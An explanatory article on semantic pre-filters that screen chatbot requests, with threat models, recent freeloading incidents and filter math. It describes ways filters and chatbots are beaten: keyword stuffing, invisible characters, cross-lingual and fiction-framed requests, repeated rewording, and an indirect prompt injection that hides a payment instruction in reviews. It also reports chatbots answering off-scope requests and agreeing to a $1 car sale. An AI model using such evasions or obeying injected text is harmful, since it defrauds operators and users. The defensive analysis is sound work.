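# Choosing a lightweight semantic input filter for a language model by the attacks it must resist

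## What is a semantic pre-filter, and whom must it stop?

A semantic pre-filter is an inexpensive check on the meaning of a request before it reaches a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and most recent chatbots. If the request fails the check, the user gets a refusal and the large model never runs. Companies might want such a filter because a large model costs money every time it reads or writes text, and because it will often help with tasks its owner never meant it to do. Unlike older filters, which look for particular words, a semantic filter should treat two requests alike if they ask for the same thing in different words.

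Semantic pre-filters come in several designs, which fail in different ways. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, a workshop paper from early 2026 by Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, compares two of them for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export control, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave a country. The researchers concluded that the choice of filter must depend on the threat model and the limits of the environment it runs in. A threat model is a statement of who may attack, what they want, what they know, what they can send and how often they can try. The researchers describe theirs in about one sentence: malicious users could use the model behind the interface at the host's expense. This concern was in the news within weeks of the paper's publication.

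### The chatbot freeloaders of 2026

On 6 March 2026 a user of X posted a "pro tip" for getting free AI out of Amazon. The post showed Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, answering a modelling question about how to turn touch-sensor readings into digital data for robots. When Tom's Hardware tried this for *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, Rufus explained the differences between x86 and ARM processors on the first try. It began to answer a question about the AI bubble but broke off, and the site's other attempts failed. In April, CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) also reproduced the behaviour. By then, the examples in circulation included a short program for the Fibonacci sequence and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. The Amazon case is therefore well supported, but the poster's claim that this was Anthropic's Claude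 "for free" is less certain, since Tom's Hardware found conflicting accounts of which model Rufus runs on.

The Chipotle case is less clear. In March a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, who runs the company Docket, appeared to show the restaurant chain's chatbot answering coding questions. CX Foundation's trade report *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated the post as genuine and added that Chipotle had since fixed the fault. About two weeks later Chipotle's communications manager, Sally Evans, told CIO that the viral post (presumably the same one) "was Photoshopped", and that the chatbot, Pepper, does not use generative AI and cannot write code. She did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use.

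In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported events that are hard to reconcile with the denial. One developer, Maksim Soltan, had worked out the protocol behind Pepper's chat window. Another, Rob Dezendorf, used it to connect Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and released the result as ChipotlAI Max. Gizmodo reported that Chipotle quickly changed its product to block such connections.

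These accounts cannot all be right. Somebody may have doctored the March image even if the chatbot could write code, but a chatbot that could not write code could not have powered a coding tool in June. Gizmodo's article does not mention the April denial and quotes nobody from Chipotle. The claim that the bot was "still live" comes from the project's own page, as quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes (2026) in *ChipotlAI-Max*. The best sign that Pepper wrote code is the reported change to the product, because a company has little reason to close a route that does not work. That change comes from one outlet's report, however, so it is only probable that Pepper wrote code.

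Other companies have had the same trouble. Sierra, a startup that supplies customer-service bots, apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after a "bad actor" got Gap's chatbot to talk about sex toys and Nazi Germany, according to The Information. One of its reporters then asked the chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of twenty, and it answered two to three bottles. In the latest and most serious case, Simon Willison noted on 20 November 2026, in *69 posts tagged “ai-misuse”*, that Claire Vo, who runs an AI tool for product managers called ChatPRD, had described groups cycling through free trials and promotional codes. Some wanted free AI, and many resold it. One used her product to build maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite. Vo is ending the free trials.

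CIO's article offers opinions on how common any of this is, but no count. The 5% of traffic it mentions repeatedly is a planning assumption. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked CIO why anyone would use a shop's chatbot when ChatGPT has a free version. Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI replied, in effect, that free versions have limits and company chatbots often have none.

### The path of a request

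In a shop's AI assistant, for example, the pre-filter scores each user's request before the main model sees it. If the request passes, the application adds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must decline) and perhaps some documents or database search results. The main model reads all of this and writes an answer. If the company has an output check, it inspects the answer before the user receives it.

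*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of a request into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered reply, with calls to outside tools and document stores in between. A pre-filter works only at the first stage, so it does not examine anything added to the request later. When it refuses a request, it avoids all the later processing, which an output check cannot do because it runs after the model has generated a reply.

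Its obvious rival is a line in the system prompt that tells the model to stick to its job. Kale calls such a line "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". The evidence is more mixed than that. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, among them a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and ran each assistant on a range of models with no filter in front. They sent legitimate questions, plainly off-topic questions from a general-knowledge exam, and the same exam questions after another model had rewritten them to look on-topic. These are some of their English results, in per cent:

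| Main model | Refused, plainly off-topic | Refused, off-topic in disguise | Refused, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9 | 99.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.6 | 92.7 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98.9 | 37.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9 | 78.0 | 0.1 |

The top rows are awkward for anyone selling pre-filters. Against users who ask openly, a strong main model with a careful system prompt already does most of the work, and these are models from 2025, whose successors may well do better. What a pre-filter adds there is the saving from not running the model at all. The lower rows make a better case for it. A company that picks a small model because it is cheap may get one that answers nearly everything, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with plain off-topic questions. (Why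 Haiku refused the disguised ones far more often is a puzzle that the paper leaves open.)

A separate check also has the advantage that it need not depend on the conversation so far. Lei and colleagues found that after a human-resources assistant running on Llama-3.3 answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for plainly off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Gemma-3 and Mistral held steady on the plain questions but became much worse at refusing disguised ones. Earlier messages cannot affect a pre-filter that scores each message alone, but such a filter also lacks context it may need. For example, "And the blue one?" is a reasonable question to ask a shop assistant, but on its own it doesn't resemble any particular topic.

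### From words to meanings

The pre-filter that takes the least compute is a list of words. It can be a blocklist, which blocks any request that contains a forbidden word, or an allowlist, which lets through only requests that contain a word from the company's field.

Blocklists and allowlists both admit requests they should stop. Synonyms and odd spellings get past a blocklist. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker puts invisible characters between the letters of a word, so that a person can still read it but the matching software doesn't find it. They also describe requests recast as fiction, which may contain no forbidden words. An attacker can get past an allowlist by keyword stuffing, which means adding on-topic terms to an off-topic request.

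Both forms also block legitimate requests. A blocklist containing "missile" would make an export-control assistant useless to the exporters it is meant to serve, and an allowlist rejects a customer's description of a broken appliance if it doesn't name the appliance.

The sources disagree about which of the two errors is worse in practice. Rzepka and colleagues write that keyword blocking produces few false alarms and many misses. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, write that guardrails relying on blacklists or curated examples have high false-positive rates. Neither paper includes a keyword list in its experiments, so their results can't settle the disagreement. The two claims may be about different kinds of list. A short list of swear words seldom blocks an innocent customer, while a long list of forbidden topics often will.

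Semantic filters start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces these lists places texts with similar meanings close together; the smaller models in the export-control study produce 768 or 1,024 numbers per text. The on-topic questions that Rzepka and colleagues print, in English translation, include "What kind of satellites are regulated?" and "What do you mean by 'designed for space'?" The off-topic ones include "What kind of disorder is ADHD?" The satellite question shares the words "What kind of" with the ADHD question, but a good embedding should place it closer to the one about space.

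The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, multiply the two lists together number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have products that sum to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each embedding has length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products sum to zero, so the similarity is also zero.

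The filter turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. For example, if a filter admits requests that resemble its topic and its threshold is 0.70, it admits a request that scores 0.72 and refuses one that scores 0.68. Raising this threshold keeps out more freeloaders but also more customers.

Two rates describe how well a filter works. The catch rate is the share of unwanted requests that the filter refuses. For example, a filter that refuses 27 of 34 unwanted requests has a catch rate of 79%. Rzepka and colleagues call this the refusal rate, and Chua and colleagues call it recall. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter refuses. A filter that refuses 3 of 100 legitimate requests has a false refusal rate of 3%.

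Neither number means much alone, since a filter that refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. In the table above, GPT-4o mini was among the better models at refusing disguised off-topic questions, but it also refused more than a third of the legitimate questions. The export-control study calls for the same caution because Rzepka and colleagues report only catch rates, some of them perfect. They used all 86 of their on-topic questions to build the filters, so they had none left for measuring false refusals.

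When attackers are rare, even a filter with a low false refusal rate can make a large share of its refusals by mistake. The smaller of the two classifiers that Chua and colleagues trained caught 95% of off-topic requests in their synthetic test, and 99% of the requests it flagged were off-topic. If the test set held equal numbers of both kinds, as their data did by design, those figures imply a false refusal rate of about 1%. If the same filter received 10,000 requests, 5% of them off-topic, it would stop 475 of the 500 off-topic requests and refuse about 95 of the 9,500 legitimate ones. Roughly one refusal in six would then be a mistake, compared with one in 100 in the test, because legitimate requests make up more of the traffic.

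### What the attacker wants

A threat model for a pre-filter can start from five questions, the first of which is what the attacker wants. Some people want free computation, like the users of Rufus. Some want harmful content, such as help with a weapon, and may try to get it with a jailbreak, a request designed to make a model break its safety rules. Others want to control the model's instructions and use prompt injection, text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's.

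Press coverage conflates these categories. Tom's Hardware and CX Foundation call the freeloading cases jailbreaks, and CIO calls them a form of prompt injection. These labels are misleading when choosing a filter, because a person who asks a shop's chatbot for a pasta recipe breaks no safety rule and may not override any instruction, if nobody told the bot to decline. Chua and colleagues make a more useful distinction. They define an off-topic request as one that is irrelevant to the scope set by the system prompt, such as asking a health policy bot for Python code, and a jailbreak as one that explicitly seeks harmful or disallowed content.

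Two kinds of filter correspond to this. A scope filter admits only requests that resemble the application's intended topic. An attack filter refuses requests that resemble known attacks or harmful requests. The first needs examples of what the company wants, and the second needs examples of what it fears. Here is how each should treat some requests if it works as intended:

| Request | Scope filter | Attack filter |
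|---|---|---|
| Shop bot: "Where is my order?" | admits | admits |
| Shop bot: a request for a sorting program | refuses | admits |
| Shop bot: a request for help with a weapon | refuses | refuses |
| Export-control bot: a question about how to evade the rules | admits | refuses |

The freeloader's request for code, in the second row, is an attack on the shop's budget. No attack filter, however good, would flag it, because nothing in it is harmful and programmers routinely send such requests to general assistants. Rzepka and colleagues make a similar point about OpenAI's and Google's moderation services, which check for categories such as toxicity or violence but not for relevance. A company that wants to stop freeloading therefore needs a different product.

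In the third row, both filters refuse. Chua and colleagues tested this overlap by randomly pairing harmful requests with the system prompts of specialised assistants and giving them to classifiers trained only to detect off-topic requests. The smaller classifier caught 99% of HarmBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests, and 86% of a set that reflects local Singaporean concerns; the larger one caught 83% and 74%. A scope filter for a narrow assistant can therefore also provide a fair amount of protection against harm. But random pairing overstates this protection because it almost never produces the fourth row, where the harmful request falls squarely within the assistant's subject. An export-control assistant should expect that kind of request.

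In December 2023, a man talked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a car for one dollar. This case, one of the older ones that CX Foundation lists, also belongs near the fourth row. A request to buy a car is clearly on-topic for a car dealer. The Air Canada case involved no attacker. The airline's chatbot promised a customer a discount that no longer existed, and the customer's question contained nothing that either kind of filter should have blocked.

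Scope filters also require the assistant to have a defined scope. Chua and colleagues concede that "off-topic" loses its meaning for an assistant whose instructions amount to "chat about anything", which leaves only an attack filter. Scope can be hard to define even for a shopping assistant. A Tom's Hardware reader objected that comparing x86 and ARM chips is just what such an assistant ought to do, since Amazon sells both. The objection is reasonable, and it means that one of the Tom's Hardware demonstrations of misuse may have been a legitimate request.

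A pre-filter also does not protect against many other threats. Zhang and colleagues list fourteen categories of threats to applications built on language models, including model theft, poisoned data and leaks from one user's session into another's. Checking the meaning of incoming requests directly addresses perhaps four or five of them.

### Knowledge, feedback, effort and source

How well a filter resists attack depends partly on what the attacker knows about it. Someone who knows only that a chatbot belongs to a shop can already guess that words like "order" and "refund" will look right. Specialist fields seem to offer more protection, but the export-control study makes different assumptions in two of its tests about how much of the vocabulary an attacker knows. For the keyword-stuffing test, Rzepka and colleagues gave their simulated attacker 6,582 technical terms from a 360-page trade-control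 booklet. For the cross-lingual attack, in which the off-topic request arrives in a language other than the one the filter was built on, they added no Japanese terms, reasoning that such an attacker would probably not know them. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the study does not test an attacker who has both the booklet and the second language.

It also matters whether the attacker can see the filter's decisions. Chatbot users nearly always can, because a refusal appears on the screen within seconds, and they can then try again. What varies is how many tries the company allows and how fast. When Soltan and Dezendorf connected Pepper to a coding tool, they made faster attempts possible, because software can send requests far faster than a person can type them. Their route also bypassed the chat window, so a check that ran only in the customer's browser would have done nothing, which is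 why a pre-filter has to run on the company's own servers.

How much effort attackers make depends on what they stand to gain. If they only want a working program, St-Maurice's question is a good one, because opening a free account elsewhere is easier than arguing with a shopping assistant. Tom's Hardware cites a Reddit post that made the same judgement about Rufus. A filter that makes misuse mildly annoying may be enough to stop such people, but it will not stop the groups that Vo describes, who resell what they take and so have a business to protect. According to Willison, Vo's logs contained requests for drawings of pelicans on bicycles, a well-known informal test, and he presumes that the groups were using it to identify the model. People who go to that length will also take the time to study a filter.

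The last question is whether the hostile text comes from the user or from a document. In one scenario from Zhang and colleagues, an assistant summarises a web page of product reviews that contains a hidden instruction to make a payment. The user's request is innocent and on-topic, so any sensible pre-filter admits it, and the hostile text enters afterwards, when the assistant reads the page. This is indirect prompt injection, and a filter that reads only the user's message cannot catch it.

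### Three grades of opponent

The answers on knowledge, feedback and effort tend to go together, and it helps to sort opponents by them.

The mildest case is the user who strays off-topic. Chua and colleagues note that people take a chatbot beyond its scope "sometimes unknowingly", as in the guest list and vodka examples. This user isn't trying to beat the filter, disguises nothing and usually gives up after one refusal. Most users who go off-topic are probably like this, though none of these reports counted them. For these users, what matters is the filter's catch rate on plain requests, and a polite refusal is as useful as a clever filter.

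The next group is copiers, who repeat a trick they have seen work. The "pro tip" on X encouraged them, and the ChipotlAI Max page went further by including step-by-step instructions for doing the same to the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. When Gizmodo wrote about the project, 824 people had starred it and dozens had made their own copies of the code. Copying takes no skill, so there are many copiers, but they all send much the same thing. Once a company has seen the trick, it can store an example and refuse messages that resemble it.

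The adaptive attacker observes the filter's decisions and changes the request accordingly. A patient one can keep rewording a refused request until its score crosses the threshold. Published tests seldom include such an attacker. Lei and colleagues call their disguised questions "adaptive", but they mean that a model rewrote each question once to suit the assistant's topic, with no feedback on whether the rewrite had worked. The keyword-stuffing test of Rzepka and colleagues has the same limit, because they drew the added terms at random and did not pick better ones when the filter refused. Both tests simulate an attacker who is much more capable than a copier but gets only one try.

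Lei and colleagues warn that even for the strongest models, a high score on their test is necessary for safety but not sufficient. They show ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answering a coding question outside their assigned role after a further round of rewriting, but withhold the details of the method. A near-perfect catch rate against fixed requests is therefore evidence that a main model, or a filter in front of one, stops strays and copiers, but only weak evidence that it stops anyone who keeps trying.

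## How do the main filter designs decide?

Every filter design turns a request into a list of numbers and applies a rule to that list. The designs differ in where the numbers come from, which examples the builder has to supply, and what must be true of attackers for the rule to work. The condition on attackers deserves the most attention, because someone whose requests don't meet it can get past the filter without any other skill.

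### Weighted word counts

The oldest design doesn't use embeddings. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version, an attack filter called PromptScreen. The filter first converts the request to lower case, replaces emoji with their names, strips punctuation, splits the text into words and discards any that contain characters other than letters. It then removes very common English words and reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "ignored" and "ignores" both become "ignore".

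The next step gives each remaining word or short phrase a weight called TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). In its simplest form the weight of a term $t$ in a request $d$ is

$$\text{tf}(t,d)\times\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times the term occurs in the request, $N$ is the number of texts in the training collection and $n_t$ is the number of those texts that contain the term. Suppose the collection holds 10,000 texts and the logarithm is to base 10. A word that occurs in half of them gets a multiplier of 0.3, and a word that occurs in only 100 gets a multiplier of 2. The result is a very long list, mostly zeros, with one place for each term in the collection.

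A linear support vector machine (SVM) then computes a score, $w\cdot x+b$, where $x$ is the request's list, $w$ is a list of learned weights, one per term, and $b$ is a constant. Each term in the request raises or lowers the score, and the sign of the score determines whether the filter refuses. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to leave the widest possible gap on either side of the boundary between the two classes of labelled examples.

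Rao and colleagues assembled 30,937 labelled prompts: 18,701 jailbreaks, 2,100 prompt injections and 10,136 harmless requests. They trained on more than 28,000 of these and tested on the rest, where the SVM reached 93.4% accuracy. It caught 96.5% of attacks and let through 87.0% of harmless requests, so its false refusal rate was about 13%. The results table labels these two rates specificity and sensitivity, respectively, because it counts "harmless" as the positive class. In most papers on attack detection, specificity is the share of harmless requests that a filter lets through, and Rao and colleagues mistakenly read the 96.5% that way in their discussion.

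The paper's other results confirm this reading, since the pipeline containing the SVM blocked 1,405 of 1,456 attacks, or 96.5%. The published percentages imply that the test set contained about 709 harmless prompts and that the SVM refused about 92 of them. That is about one in eight, a rate that would soon draw complaints if a shop's assistant refused customers that often.

The same correction changes the comparison with ShieldGemma, Google's guard model (a separate language model trained to judge whether text is safe or permitted). Rao and colleagues' table shows that it let through about 95% of the attacks and refused only 2% of the harmless prompts, although their text says it blocked most inputs. The rise in accuracy from 35.1% to 93.4% is therefore an improvement on a model that refused almost nothing in this test.

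PromptScreen works if future attackers use much the same words as past ones. Rao and colleagues call the filter semantic, but "buy" and "purchase" are separate entries in its list, and it can link them only if training happens to give them similar weights. If a request contains no term from the training collection, every entry in its list is zero and the score is $b$. A filter trained only on English would therefore give nearly every request in an unfamiliar language the same verdict. The tidying step can also lose evidence, because it discards words that an attacker has disguised with digits or symbols.

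Even so, *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) favors word counts. It recommends running a simple linear detector on every request and leaving harder cases to later checks. It argues mainly that the make-up of the training data matters more than the size of the model, and that PromptScreen's good results support using a linear screen but don't explain why one works.

### The average on-topic question

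The centroid filter in the export-control study is a scope filter. Rzepka and colleagues embedded their 86 on-topic questions and averaged the embeddings number by number. The average, $C$, is the centroid:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i,\qquad \text{refuse } q \text{ if } \cos(q,C)<T$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th on-topic question, $q$ is the embedding of the new request and $T$ is the threshold.

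The rule works if legitimate requests form one compact cluster and unwanted requests fall outside it. The designer doesn't have to guess what freeloaders will want. Requests for a pasta recipe and a sorting program should both score low because neither is about export control, even if the designer never thought of them.

The centroid needs only on-topic examples, but Rzepka and colleagues also used off-topic examples to set the threshold. They chose the $T$ that gave the highest accuracy on the 86 on-topic and 86 off-topic questions together. A company with no off-topic examples could instead set $T$ so that, say, 95% of its on-topic examples pass, but it would not know the catch rate until it had some unwanted requests to test.

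A threshold chosen for one embedding model also may not work for another. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) explains that scores from modern embeddings tend to fall in a narrow part of that range because the embeddings point in broadly similar directions. All the similarities between document centroids in that study were zero or above. With some models, unrelated texts might score 0.70 and related ones 0.80, so a threshold of 0.60 would admit both and one of 0.90 would refuse both.

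### A worked example

Suppose an assistant's three on-topic examples have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28), all of length 1. A request arrives with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.9.

The average of the three examples is (0.92, 0.293), which has a length of 0.966. The request's similarity to this centroid is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.92+0.8\times0.293}{0.966}=\frac{0.787}{0.966}\approx0.81$$

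so the centroid filter refuses it. A filter that compares the request with its nearest on-topic example reaches the opposite verdict. The request's similarities to the three examples are 0.60, 0.96 and 0.80, and the highest of these is above 0.9, so this filter admits it.

When all embeddings have length 1, the similarity to the centroid is the average similarity to the examples divided by the length of the centroid. Here the average of 0.60, 0.96 and 0.80 is 0.787, the same number as in the fraction above. A request therefore has to resemble the examples as a group to pass the centroid filter, whereas resembling just one can be enough to pass the nearest-example filter.

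For a narrow topic, the centroid is usually the safer choice. The examples lie close together, so legitimate requests tend to resemble all of them, and one odd or mislabelled example barely moves the average. Under the nearest-example rule, the filter would admit every request that resembled that bad example.

A single centroid works less well for broad topics. A bank's assistant, for example, might have one example about mortgages at (1, 0) and one about lost cards at (0, 1). The centroid is (0.5, 0.5), and each example has a similarity of only 0.71 to it, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would refuse both of the questions used to build it. Yet it would give a perfect score to a request at (0.71, 0.71), whose similarity to each example is also only 0.71. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would admit both legitimate questions, but also everything between them. Computing a separate centroid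 for each subject, or comparing each request with its nearest example, would work better.

A short centroid is a rough sign of this problem. Its length is 0.97 for the first assistant and 0.71 for the bank. Some models place all their embeddings close together, so these lengths should only be compared between topics under the same model. Export control is an unusually narrow subject for a chatbot, so good centroid results there are weak evidence that the method would work for a department store's assistant.

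### Lookup against stored attacks

The codebook filter uses the nearest-example rule the other way round. Its stored examples are attacks, and a high similarity leads to a refusal. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, compute

$$s(x)=\max_{c\,\in\,\text{codebook}}\cos(x,c)$$

and refuse the request if $s(x)$ reaches the threshold.

The codebook started as 15,237 prompts that a public dataset labels unsafe. Duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones were removed, and the rest were kept only if at least one of two existing guard models also judged them unsafe. This left 13,811 prompts, all in English. The chosen threshold caught the most attacks while refusing no more than 1% of the safe prompts in the validation data.

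The method needs no training, so a company that discovers a new trick in its logs can add an example and be protected against close copies within minutes. The filter can also report which stored attack a request matched, as the codebook filter in Rao and colleagues' pipeline does. Staff who handle complaints can then see why a customer was refused.

The codebook filter relies on new attacks resembling old ones. Alanova and colleagues found that it did well on attacks written to familiar templates and poorly on more varied ones. The obvious remedy is a larger codebook, but that can also increase mistaken refusals. Because the score is a maximum, a new entry can raise a request's score but never lower it, so if the threshold stays the same, new entries can only increase refusals.

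Alanova and colleagues measured the effect of codebook size on English prompts from the dataset that supplied the codebook. With a quarter of the codebook, the filter caught 94.8% of the attacks and refused 63.2% of the safe prompts. With all of it, the rates were 98.1% and 80.1%. Both false refusal rates are too high for practical use, and both come from a much looser threshold than the one that met the 1% limit. At that stricter threshold, the full codebook caught only 25.6% of the same kind of English attack. A company that keeps adding examples will have to keep checking its threshold and will probably have to raise it.

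The PromptScreen results raise another doubt about codebooks. A pair of off-the-shelf classifiers in that pipeline caught 50.62% of the attacks, with or without the codebook filter. The SVM caught 96.50%, both alone and when combined with the classifiers and the codebook filter. If these figures are right, the codebook filter caught nothing that the other components had missed. Rao and colleagues nevertheless credit the combination with blocking all 1,456 attacks, though 51 got through the filters and then failed against the main model.

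### Classifiers on embeddings

An embedding classifier scores a request with the same formula as the word-count filter, $w\cdot x+b$, but $x$ is the request's embedding. Rzepka and colleagues scaled every embedding to length 1, then trained a linear SVM on their 86 on-topic and 86 off-topic questions.

The SVM is similar to the centroid filter. If all embeddings have length 1, the centroid rule is also a linear score, with $w=C/\lVert C\rVert$ and $b=-T$, and both filters admit the requests that fall inside a single round patch on a sphere. The centroid filter centers that patch on the average on-topic question, while the SVM shifts the center away from the off-topic examples in its training data.

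In the earlier example, the choice of off-topic example can change whether the SVM admits the same request. With the same three on-topic embeddings and one off-topic example at (0, 1), the widest gap between the two classes gives $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$. The request at (0.6, 0.8) scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the SVM admits it because the score is positive. If the off-topic example were at (0.5, 0.87), the boundary would fall on the other side of the request and the SVM would refuse it.

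An embedding classifier works well if its off-topic training examples are typical of what people later send. Eighty-six off-topic questions can hardly represent every subject other than export control. This may be one reason Rzepka and colleagues found the centroid more robust to keyword stuffing than the SVM, even though the SVM had more information to learn from.

Most early work on embedding classifiers concerned attack filters. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected 467,057 prompts, a little under a quarter of them malicious, and embedded them with three different models. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the malicious and harmless prompts overlapped. They inferred that a linear boundary would do badly and that methods based on decision trees would do better. With OpenAI's embeddings, a random forest,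 which combines the verdicts of many decision trees, reached an F1 score of 0.867, against 0.80 for logistic regression, a linear method. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of refusals that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

The plots are weaker evidence than the scores. One set of plots used only the first two principal components, which kept about a quarter of the variation in the embeddings, so a clean boundary could have existed in the rest. *The Mirror Design Pattern* reports that, with carefully arranged training data, a linear screen on text features achieved a higher catch rate than Ayub and Majumdar's non-linear models. The two sets of results come from different data, so this is not a direct comparison.

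*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, NVIDIA, 2025) compares classifiers with nearest-neighbour lookup, using 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks. The lookup stored harmless prompts as well as attacks. The best classifier, a random forest, refused 0.9% of the harmless prompts and missed 21.9% of the jailbreaks. The best lookup refused 3.1% and missed 12.0%. Galinkin and Sablotny preferred the random forest for its higher F1 score, 0.83 against 0.79, but a company that worried more about jailbreaks than about annoying customers could reasonably choose the lookup.

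Their results on other datasets varied much more. On ToxicChat, a public collection of prompts that includes some jailbreaks among other undesirable prompts, the same random forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks. It missed only 4% on JailbreakHub, which Galinkin and Sablotny call their most realistic test. But they credit both JailbreakHub and the largest part of their training data to the same 2024 work by Shen and colleagues, so the random forest had probably been trained on many of the test prompts. The ToxicChat figure is the better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

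### Prototypes after fine-tuning

The filters above use an existing embedding model unchanged. General embedding models place texts by subject and phrasing, which suits a scope filter but is less useful for telling a harmful question from a harmless one on the same subject. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) retrains the embedding model first and then uses a very simple rule.

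The retraining uses pairs of labelled texts. It moves two harmful texts closer together, does the same for two harmless texts, and moves a harmful and a harmless text apart. This is called contrastive fine-tuning. Qiu and Li then sorted the harmful examples into between four and twelve clusters and took the average of each as a prototype, and they did the same for the harmless examples. Their method, which they call JDPI, measures the distance from a new request to the nearest harmful prototype, $d_h$, and to the nearest harmless one, $d_b$. They convert the two distances into a probability, but the rule amounts to

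$$\text{refuse if } d_b-d_h\ge m$$

for a margin $m$ that they tuned on validation data. If $m$ is zero, the nearer prototype decides.

Qiu and Li compared JDPI with a linear classifier trained on the same fine-tuned embeddings. JDPI was 0.30 percentage points less accurate on each of two collections of ordinary and adversarial prompts, scoring 94.13% against the classifier's 94.43% on WildGuardMix and 95.24% against 95.54% on WildJailbreak. The gap widened to 1.76 points (80.48% against 82.24%) on BeaverTailsQA, where the filter judges a question together with its answer.

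The fine-tuning made far more difference than the rule. It raised JDPI's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 points across the four benchmarks in the study. When Qiu and Li gave the trained classifier extra information about clusters, its accuracy on those three datasets rose by 0.26 points at most and sometimes fell. A team with limited time therefore has good reason to work on the embedding model before trying elaborate classifiers.

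Although JDPI needs comparatively little labelled data, it still needs a lot. On the three larger benchmarks, Qiu and Li used about 6,000 to 8,000 examples to adapt the model and build the prototypes, and a similar number for validation. The classifier needed 36,000 more. A company with 86 questions could not follow the same procedure.

Accuracy also fell when the filters were tested on a different benchmark from the one they were built on. Qiu and Li tried all twelve such pairings. JDPI was more accurate than the classifier in eight of them, and by 1.59 points on average. But it refused an average of 33% of harmless inputs and missed 26% of harmful ones, while the classifier refused 47% and missed 17%. These error rates are too high for either to be the only filter in a customer-facing product.

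The study also tested conversations in which the attacker spreads a request over several messages. A conversation counted as blocked if the filter flagged it at any turn. The classifier, whose threshold had been tuned on complete prompts, flagged every conversation, including the harmless ones. JDPI flagged 51% of the harmless conversations when it read each message alone and 22% when it read everything the user had written so far. With the longer text, it also missed fewer harmful conversations (4.2% instead of 6.3%). Reading earlier messages can therefore make a pre-filter more accurate, but it requires processing more text.

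This kind of fine-tuning suits only attack filters. It trains the model to place a harmless question about tax close to a harmless question about gardening, while a scope filter needs to keep the two apart.

### Small encoders

An encoder is a neural network that turns text into numbers. A builder can train a small encoder and its final decision together, instead of putting a separate rule on top of fixed embeddings. Chua and colleagues, at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) and the National University of Singapore, did this for their off-topic detector. It takes the system prompt and the user's request, and outputs the probability that the request is off-topic for that prompt. One trained detector can therefore serve many assistants. A team launching a new assistant supplies its system prompt and doesn't need a list of sample questions.

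Since no real traffic exists before launch, Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write the training data. They asked it for system prompts, each with on-topic and off-topic requests, and varied the subject, length and style. This produced more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests, of which they used a small part.

They built two versions. The smaller, with 33 million parameters in its base model, embeds the system prompt and the request separately, then combines the results and classifies them. The larger joins the two texts and reads them as one, which allows it to relate individual words in the request to words in the system prompt from the start. On 17,201 held-out pairs the two versions scored 0.97 and 0.99 on F1. These are the results of some simpler methods on the same pairs:

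| Method | Catch rate | Share of refusals that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between system prompt and request | 42% | 97% | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours among six stored examples | 63% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Larger encoder without the extra training | 93% | 53% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the request | 99% | 95% | 0.97 |

The score of 0.59 makes cosine similarity look worse than it is, because Chua and colleagues set its threshold by rule of thumb and the filter refused too few prompts. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.89. This means that a randomly chosen off-topic pair has a lower similarity than a randomly chosen on-topic pair 89% of the time. A better threshold would have closed part of the gap, but the trained detectors, with an AUC of 0.99, would still have done better.

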